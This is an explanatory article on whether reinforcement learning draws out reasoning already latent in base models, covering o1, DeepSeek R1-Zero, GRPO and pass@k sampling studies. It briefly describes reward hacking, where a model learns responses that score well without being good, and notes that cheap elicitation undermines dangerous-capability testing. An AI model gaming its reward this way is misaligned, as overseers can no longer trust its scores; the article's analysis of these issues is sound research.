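# Reasoning abilities drawn out of existing base models by reinforcement learning

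## Base models, reinforcement learning and what "latent ability" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train the network to predict what comes next across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model by fine-tuning it on examples, applying reinforcement learning, or both. Post-training turns a predictor of text into a chatbot. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, it has also produced reasoning models, which work through hard mathematics and programming problems at length before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning alone could turn an existing base model into a reasoning model, for a small fraction of what the base model had cost.

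Researchers disagree about how much of the ability the base model already had. This matters for testing models for dangerous abilities, because a low score on one version of a model gives little reassurance if a further step that takes little effort would bring out much more ability.

### From raw text to a base model

The pieces of text are tokens, typically a short word or part of a longer one. During training, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The method scales so well because nobody has to label the text, but it also doesn't distinguish good text from bad. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token gets equal weight,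 so the network learns from a flawed proof on a forum just as it does from a correct one.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of one such model, from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. A mid-training stage followed, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The team included instructions and written-out reasoning in this mix to prepare the model for post-training. A further stage of training on long documents completed the base model. All this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, and the first round of post-training took about nine more. By 2025, then, a base model could already have been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, which complicates any claim about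 where the reasoning came from.

### Why it continues text, and what post-training changes

A base model responds to a question with text that would plausibly follow it on a page, which is sometimes an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, however, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time, so it could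 answer but did not do so reliably.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the training objective but changes the text, so the model learns to predict good responses to prompts. People or other models write these responses. Reinforcement learning has no target text. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used both methods. Their contractors wrote example responses for fine-tuning, then ranked sampled outputs. The team trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward.

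Wang and colleagues show that one formula covers all of these methods. Each update moves the parameters in the direction

w × ∇ log π(next token | text so far)

where π is the probability the model assigns and w is a weight. In pretraining w is 1 for every token. In supervised fine-tuning it is still 1, but only selected text gets in. In reinforcement learning w depends on the score, and in many versions it is negative for a response that did worse than its siblings.

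In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own attempts. If it tries a problem sixteen times and fails every time, all the attempts get the same score, which gives no basis for favoring one over another. The base model must therefore solve some training problems some of the time for training to start improving it. Progress on easy problems may then bring harder ones within reach, so the finished model may solve problems that the base model could not.

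### Chain of thought, and answers a program can check

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Prompted for only the answer, the model gave 27. Prompted with an example that showed its working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Putting eight such examples in the prompt more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, without changing their parameters. The effect appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

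The gain vanished in two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so extra output alone was not the cause. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. The written steps apparently account for some of the gain, because each one becomes input for the next.

If longer reasoning helps, the obvious next step is to train models to do it, which requires a way to grade their responses. Human graders are slow and expensive. A reward model is fast but imperfect, and under heavy training the language model tends to learn to produce responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks for this reason. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the responses. For mathematics, the program compares the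 final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the submission against tests. A correct answer is rewarded regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

Marking answers by program allows training on a much larger scale. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million marked answers, which would be too expensive for human judges to mark. But no such program exists for judging whether an essay is good or advice is wise, and a program that checks only the final answer will reward lucky guesses.

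### The tests

Five benchmarks recur in this literature. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a larger set of competition mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates entrants against one another, so a model's result is a rating or a percentile among human contestants. LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems with their dates, so testers can exclude problems that might have been in a model's training data.

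Frontier models of 2026 have largely saturated the older of these benchmarks. Even Olmo 3.1 Think, a modest reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scores 96.2% on MATH, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Its base model scores 43.8%, but the two scores come from different test suites, so the difference only roughly measures what post-training added. The benchmarks are still useful here for comparing models before and after post-training.

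### Counting attempts

A language model usually generates each token by sampling at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. A majority vote grades only the most common final answer among k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and its average over a set of problems is the model's coverage of that set.

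Drawing k samples once and seeing whether any is right gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who were testing OpenAI's programming model Codex, drew n = 200 samples for each problem instead, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain only wrong answers, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one right answer. This estimate is unbiased, while the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is too low on average.

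If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 27%, so the model solves the problem at least once about 73% of the time. With 256 attempts, that rises to about 99%. A majority vote would almost certainly give a wrong answer, unless the wrong answers were so varied that the right one was still the most common. The model can therefore look hopeless or nearly perfect on the same problem, depending on which measure the tester reports.

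Pass@k does not measure the ability to identify a correct answer among the k attempts. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of their 164 programming problems in one attempt, and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts and the tests were used to select a correct one. When the team instead chose the attempt whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the apparent gain was unavailable to a user without the tests.

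Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Blind guessing on four-option questions, the format of GPQA Diamond, gives a pass@16 of 99%. Blind guessing among the thousand possible AIME answers gives a pass@1024 of about 64%. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k to mark the boundary of what a model can solve. They accept that lucky guesses are a problem in mathematics, and they read a subset of the chains of thought by hand. Programs that must pass a whole set of tests are much harder to get right by accident.

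### Three things "already there" can mean

Latent ability here means ability that a model does not normally show but that a stated method can bring out with a stated amount of resources. The term means almost nothing unless the method and resources are specified. People who say that an ability "was already in the base model" may be making any of three claims.

They may mean that the base model produces correct reasoning at a measurable rate. Correct solutions among a stated number of samples support this if somebody has read the reasoning or if guessing can't pass the test. A long run of failures on problems that the trained model routinely solves would be evidence against it, but wouldn't establish that the rate is zero. After 1,024 straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The number of samples also has to be limited because, as Yue and colleagues concede,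 even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a different prompt may lead to a different conclusion.

A more demanding claim is that a method requiring little data or compute can make the model reason correctly and reliably. The method might be a better prompt, a way of choosing among samples without the answer key, or a brief fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues partly support this claim, since their method needs only eight examples, but a doubled score can still be far from reliable. Full support would require such a method to bring the base model's pass@1 close to that of the model given much more training. If a determined search left a wide gap, that would be evidence against the claim, though not conclusive, because an untried prompt might work. Brief fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model could close the gap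 without supporting the claim, because it may teach the model an ability it lacked.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) made an early version of this claim about following instructions. It suggested that OpenAI's post-training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because a procedure using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining has limited power to teach anything new. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since how much a model can learn from a small amount of well-chosen training is what's in dispute. Post-training has also grown relative to pretraining. Olmo 3.1 Think got an additional 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors, which is about 12% of the processor-days in the main pretraining run, not counting earlier post-training.

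Finally, people may mean only that substantial further training brings the ability out. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Such a loose claim is hard to refute, since any network that learns something had the potential to learn it. Comparing base models makes the claim more informative. If the same training succeeds on one and fails on another, the first contained something that the second lacked. Similar success on both would suggest that the ability comes mostly from the training. If a prompt can quickly bring out the same ability, substantial further training wasn't necessary.

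These claims can be true together. A base model might solve a problem in 2% of attempts, show no improvement from any low-effort method, and reach 90% after weeks of reinforcement learning. Two commentators who agree on all of these measurements could then truthfully describe them differently, one saying that the ability was there all along and the other that the training created it.

Any reasoning model therefore raises two separate questions. The first is which abilities its base model had, in which of these senses, and how much effort it took to draw them out. The second is whether anyone could have detected those abilities with the methods available before the training that made them obvious.

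## What OpenAI and DeepSeek reported about their own training runs

OpenAI published scores for its first reasoning models but almost nothing about how it had obtained them. DeepSeek released its trained models along with its algorithm and settings, so much of the later argument about base models concerns a single DeepSeek training run.

### o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the company said large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI compared both versions with GPT-4o, its main chatbot model at the time.

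| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, pass@1 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

Scores hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that mostly tests knowledge. The gains were much larger on problems that take many steps. They differed even within GPQA Diamond, where o1 scored 92.8% on physics against GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% on biology against 61.6%. This is roughly what one would expect if the training mainly improved how the model used what it already knew, although GPT-4o's 88% on MMLU left little room for improvement there.

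Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about four points, so its correct answers were rarely its most common ones. OpenAI did not report how often at least one of the 64 attempts was correct, which would have been more informative about latent ability.

The announcement also includes two graphs of o1's pass@1 on AIME. One shows accuracy rising smoothly as OpenAI uses more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising as the model uses more compute to think about each problem. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain takes more compute than the last. Because o1's score depends on how long it thinks, and OpenAI generally tested it with the maximum thinking time, a tester who allowed less would have measured a lower score.

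Choosing among many attempts also helped o1, whose AIME score reached 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 samples per problem. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing submissions at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, so even after reinforcement learning the model could generate many more correct programs than it could identify.

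OpenAI did not name the base model, describe the training problems, explain how it scored responses or say how much compute it used. It called the process "highly data-efficient" without saying how much data that meant. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation.

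GPT-4o is a poor substitute for that starting model. OpenAI had already post-trained it and did not say whether it shares a base model with o1. The gap between 9.3% and 74.4% could come from a better base model, different fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning, longer thinking or some mixture of these. A proper comparison requires scores for the same base model before and after training, which DeepSeek provided four months later.

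### R1-Zero's training, step by step

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team skipped fine-tuning on worked examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the run in detail.

DeepSeek first placed each question in a fixed template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a user's question and then answers it, putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. It gives no advice on how to reason. The template matters because a base model may not treat a bare question as something to answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition problems with no template. V3-Base was the least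 likely to attempt an answer, and DeepSeek's template made it more likely to do so.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A program gave each response two equally weighted rewards: an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters, and the next step began with new questions. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps.

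The paper lists about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads but exclude proofs, which a program cannot easily mark. R1-Zero may not have trained on exactly this set. At 32 questions a step, the run would have gone through 80,000 problems about four times, but DeepSeek reports 1.6 passes through the data.

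### How the algorithm uses successes and failures

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares each response with the other responses to the same question. If the 16 responses receive rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage does the job of the weight w in the general formula for post-training.

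Suppose two of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 follow the format, so only correctness varies. The mean accuracy reward is 2/16 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38, so the two correct responses together have as much weight as the 14 wrong ones.

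If a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A lone success among 16 gets +3.87, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes strongly. If half are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If none or all are correct, correctness provides no signal, though the model may still learn to follow the format if some responses used the tags and others did not.

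A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one success in about 15% of its groups of 16 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁶). At a success rate of 0.1%, this falls to 1.6%. A single pass over a thousand different problems, each with a 1% success rate, would still give the algorithm about 150 groups to learn from, and what it learned might help with the other problems.

Learning therefore has to start from something the base model sometimes does, and V3-Base could already solve many hard math problems. DeepSeek reported that near the start of training, the model solved about 55% of MATH problems at the hardest level and 78% at the next level down. By the end, it solved about 90% and 95%.

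Some of the successes would have been lucky guesses. The science questions had four to eight options, so blind guessing would succeed between 12.5% and 25% of the time. In a group with four lucky guesses, each would get an advantage of +1.73, even if the reasoning before it was nonsense. This should mostly average out over many questions, because lucky guesses don't consistently follow one way of reasoning, but they still make the signal noisier.

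GRPO limits how much credit an update can gain by changing the probability of a response. It also applies a penalty, with a small coefficient of 0.001, that discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps because a model trained for thousands of steps may need to move far from where it started. The penalty therefore did not tie R1-Zero to V3-Base for the whole run.

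### What changed in the scores

R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. A majority vote among 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both of the trained model's scores are well above the average for human entrants.

DeepSeek also post-trained V3-Base in the more usual way, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, to make the chatbot DeepSeek-V3. V3 and R1-Zero have the same base, so they make a closer comparison than GPT-4o and o1. The table also includes R1, which DeepSeek built later for general use. SimpleQA tests recall of short, obscure facts, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a limit on length.

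| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | not reported | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | not reported | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| MMLU | 87.1% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA | 20.1% | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

V3's 39.2% on AIME suggests that the starting score of 15.6% understates what the base model could do with modest further training, though the gap to 77.9% is still large. V3 is an imperfect control because its fine-tuning examples may have carried over reasoning from stronger models, and its post-training used only about a twentieth as much computing time as R1-Zero's.

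As with o1, the MMLU score barely changed. The SimpleQA score rose by ten points, although DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on reasoning problems, which are unlikely to teach obscure facts. If DeepSeek tested R1-Zero and its base model with comparable prompts, much of that rise must come from better recall of facts already stored in the base model. But R1-Zero became worse than the base model at following instructions, and the only instruction its rewards covered was to use the required tags.

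Some AIME 2024 problems may have been in the base model's training text, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that shared any sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution, but acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high school olympiad is a better check because it took place after the training text ends. V3 scored 43.2% on it and R1-Zero scored 88.1%, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

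### Longer responses and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although no reward depended on length. Liu and colleagues later ran both the base model and R1-Zero on 500 MATH problems. The average correct response had grown from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206.

DeepSeek also looked for signs of self-checking by counting ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "however" and "but". Three people drew up the list. Use of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team interpreted this as the model learning particular forms of reflection at particular stages.

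The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because "but" and "however" are common in any long piece of reasoning. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, responses became about eight times longer. If DeepSeek counted words per response, that growth alone could explain a five- to sevenfold increase, and reflective words might not have become more frequent relative to length. The late rise of "wait" is harder to explain this way, since the word was nearly absent while responses were already growing.

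But at almost the same time, at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. It reports that both performance and response length jumped as a result. The model now had more room to reconsider an answer, and it could earn rewards for correct solutions too long for the old limit. Some of the apparently spontaneous change late in the run may therefore have resulted from DeepSeek's decision.

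The most famous evidence is an excerpt in which an intermediate version of the model works on an equation with nested square roots. After several lines of algebra it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again. DeepSeek presented this as a striking example of a model learning to rethink. But the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first one did, and the published excerpt ends before an answer. It shows the model going back over its work, but not that doing so helped. It also doesn't establish that training created the behaviour, since Liu and colleagues found similar passages in responses from V3-Base.

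### Whether GRPO itself makes answers longer

DeepSeek attributes the longer responses to the model learning that more thinking helps. Liu and colleagues propose that the algorithm may be partly responsible. The version of GRPO they analyse divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so long and short responses have the same total weight.

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38 and is 500 tokens long, each token gets a push of −0.00076. If it is 5,000 tokens long, each token gets a tenth of that, −0.000076. Training therefore discourages each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones, so a model that keeps failing at hard problems will tend to write longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, tokens in short responses get more encouragement than tokens in long ones.

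Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. They removed both divisions and compared the corrected algorithm with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Responses grew longer as rewards increased with both algorithms, but with ordinary GRPO they kept growing even after rewards were improving more slowly. The corrected algorithm prevented much of this later growth and produced considerably shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy.

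This is good evidence that an increase in length can be partly an artefact. It is less clear how much of R1-Zero's increase was one, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat DeepSeek's run on V3-Base. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* also treats each response as a whole and does not divide by length. DeepSeek's software may still have done so, since software can differ from the published formula. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source programs for a related algorithm whose formula does not include it.

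The algorithm's bias also cannot easily explain why correct answers became eight times longer, since on its own it should make them shorter. Training that lengthened wrong answers could have lengthened correct ones too, because the same network produces both. A simpler explanation is that longer reasoning helped R1-Zero solve problems, and that any bias in the algorithm made its wrong answers even longer.

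### The cost compared with the base model

DeepSeek gave no cost or hardware figures in the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It added them in the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published that September. The R1-Zero run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors for about 198 hours, or 101,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the run cost $202,000.

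According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training V3-Base took 2,664,000 hours on the same type of processor, or about $5.3 million at the same price. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning therefore cost 3.8% as much. The comparable figure for Olmo 3.1 Think was about 12%, so R1-Zero's was unusually low even among models whose developers have published figures.

Both numbers come from DeepSeek, but they are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the size of the model and the amount of text that V3's training took about 2.5 million processor-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reports for all stages. The nearest comparison for the reinforcement learning is MiniMax-M1, a somewhat smaller model from another Chinese company. Its reinforcement learning took about 258,000 H800 hours and cost $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build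 an LLM* (2026). That is about two and a half times R1-Zero's total.

DeepSeek's $202,000 covers the computing time for one successful run. It excludes salaries, the price of the processors and the earlier experiments on smaller models that gave the team confidence to attempt the large one. An outsider starting from nothing would have needed to spend far more, but might not have needed to if they already had V3-Base and DeepSeek's instructions.

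Given the run's low cost, OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 applies here too, that so little training is unlikely to have taught the model much that was new. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so the run's 5.3 million marks together carried less than one megabyte. That seems too little to contain everything needed to do competition mathematics. It seems much more plausible that the training selected among methods the model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

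The attempts a model generates also shape what it learns, along with the information about which ones succeeded. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, without learning from human games. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero had a search procedure that explored many possible moves and R1-Zero did not. Still, it shows that a system that generates its own experience can build a complex skill from feedback as simple as the result of a game. The small amount of feedback makes it more likely that R1-Zero relied heavily on its base model, but it doesn't rule out that R1-Zero also learned new methods during training.

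### Which base models improved

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and made no good use of the extra reasoning. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that how well reinforcement learning works on a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

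The gains from training also depended on the starting model. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba base model, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero after a run of similar length. If training alone had supplied the ability, the two scores should have been closer. However, the runs differed in more than model size, because the base models had also learned from different text and the Qwen model never got the longer response limit.

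Another result in *DeepSeek-R1* is evidence against a simple size threshold. The team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. One of the models that had failed was the same size, so Qwen2-Math-7B's earlier training in mathematics probably made the difference. However, DeepSeek doesn't describe the failed attempt in enough detail to rule out changes in the training method.

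DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. Its training text could not have included o1's reasoning, so the improvement cannot depend on it. But people had already written plenty of mathematical reasoning by then, and the experiment does not show that the model could have improved if its training text had left that out.

### How R1 differs from R1-Zero

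R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was difficult to read, so DeepSeek built R1 as a more usable model with several rounds of training. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. It then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. The resulting model produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, which the team combined with 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks to fine-tune V3-Base again. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. These steps made R1 much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions, but added only two points on AIME. R1 is also weaker evidence than R1-Zero about where reasoning comes from, because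 DeepSeek deliberately trained it on first-person examples of reflection and checking. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects the company's engineering.

### One run, described by its developer

Outsiders can verify much of what DeepSeek reports. The company released R1-Zero and its base model, so anyone with enough hardware can test them, as Liu and colleagues did. DeepSeek's account of what happened during training is harder to check because it relies on the company's own records. That account also covers only one run from V3-Base. The experiments on Qwen models support the general finding that accuracy rises, but a second run from V3-Base might have produced "wait" thousands of steps earlier or favoured another word.

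A more serious gap is that DeepSeek published no comparisons for V3-Base that would separate the possible causes of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team could have trained V3-Base for the same number of steps with rewards unrelated to correctness, to measure how much of the improvement came from getting used to the template and producing longer answers. It could have fine-tuned the base model on its own correct solutions, to test whether reinforcement learning was necessary. It could also have sampled V3-Base hundreds of times on each AIME problem and reported the coverage. Without these comparisons, the figures are consistent with the model becoming reliable at what it could already do, learning new methods, or both.

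DeepSeek also had reason to prefer the more exciting interpretation, because a company gains more attention from a machine that teaches itself to reason than from one that becomes more consistent. The team wrote that the "aha moment" let it witness "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning", and it chose which excerpt to print. Gibney reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, for *Nature*, that peer reviewers' comments led the team to reduce its humanlike descriptions of the model and to clarify what kinds of data the model had trained on.

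The published paper still supports both sides. It describes sophisticated reasoning as emerging during reinforcement learning, but it also says that V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of written-out reasoning and could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Outsiders can measure how often those solutions were correct by giving the base model the same problems and sampling many answers to each.

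## Sampling base models many times to see what they could already solve

Several groups have sampled hundreds of answers per problem from open base models smaller than V3-Base. Yue and colleagues published the best-known results in April 2025. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new kinds of problems, the trained model should solve some problems that its base model fails no matter how many answers are sampled. Instead, they found that with enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than the trained ones.

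### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B. Other groups had already applied zero-RL to these models and released the trained versions. Yue and colleagues gave each base model and its trained counterpart the same problems, from GSM8K up to AIME 2024, and drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem. Both models got the same prompt, sampling settings and limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The prompt contained no worked examples, because these might have improved the base model's reasoning.

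With a single attempt, the trained models are far ahead, and the strongest leads by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. But the base models' scores climb faster as the number of attempts grows, and they overtake the trained models within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model leads by about nine points at 128 attempts.

The team saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures. Those comparisons started from fine-tuned models rather than base models, because open-source developers usually begin such training that way. One of the programming models had already learned from R1's outputs.

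Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, which let them follow its coverage during the run. They used 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH for training and kept another 821 for testing.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
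| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 150, pass@1 on the test problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, or about seven problems. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when the model was mainly improving on its training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, its pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on those problems but by only three points on the test problems. The paper's claim that base models consistently do better is too strong for this experiment, because the early result is close to a tie. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms the team compared also finished marginally above the base model on the test problems.

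Even a tie counts against the idea that the training taught the model to solve new problems. The training also left most of the base model's coverage unused. The six algorithms produced models with a pass@1 between 23.8% and 28.1% on the test problems, whereas the base model solved 69.1% of them within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues treat this gap of more than 40 points as ability that better training could make reliable. But some of the base model's correct answers may have been luck, so the gap may overstate that ability.

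### Reading the base model's solutions

To see whether the right answers came from sound reasoning, the team took the GSM8K problems that each model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read by hand every response that had the right answer. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model had used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23.

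For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model occasionally gave the correct answer without writing any reasoning. The base model had solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. The researchers set one aside as ambiguous and found sound reasoning on five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model.

This evidence covers only six problems and one 7-billion-parameter model, and the marking may have been generous. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model has to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. It uses the right method but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out to give the correct answer, 73, but a strict marker would have failed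 the solution. The contest also took place before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the answer might have been in the model's training data.

The team's other test uses perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds a piece of text. For a response of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | text so far))

Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses each from the base model and the trained model on two AIME problems, then measured the responses' perplexity under the base model. Lower perplexity means the model gives the text a higher probability, and a perplexity of 1 would mean it gave every token a probability of 100%. The trained model's responses had perplexities about as low as those of the base model's most typical responses. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already within the range of what the base model tends to write.

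This test covers only two problems, and it can miss the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a thousand. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 0.7%, yet the base model would produce it only about once in a thousand tries. Low perplexity therefore shows that the two models produce similar text, but not that the base model would find the solution.

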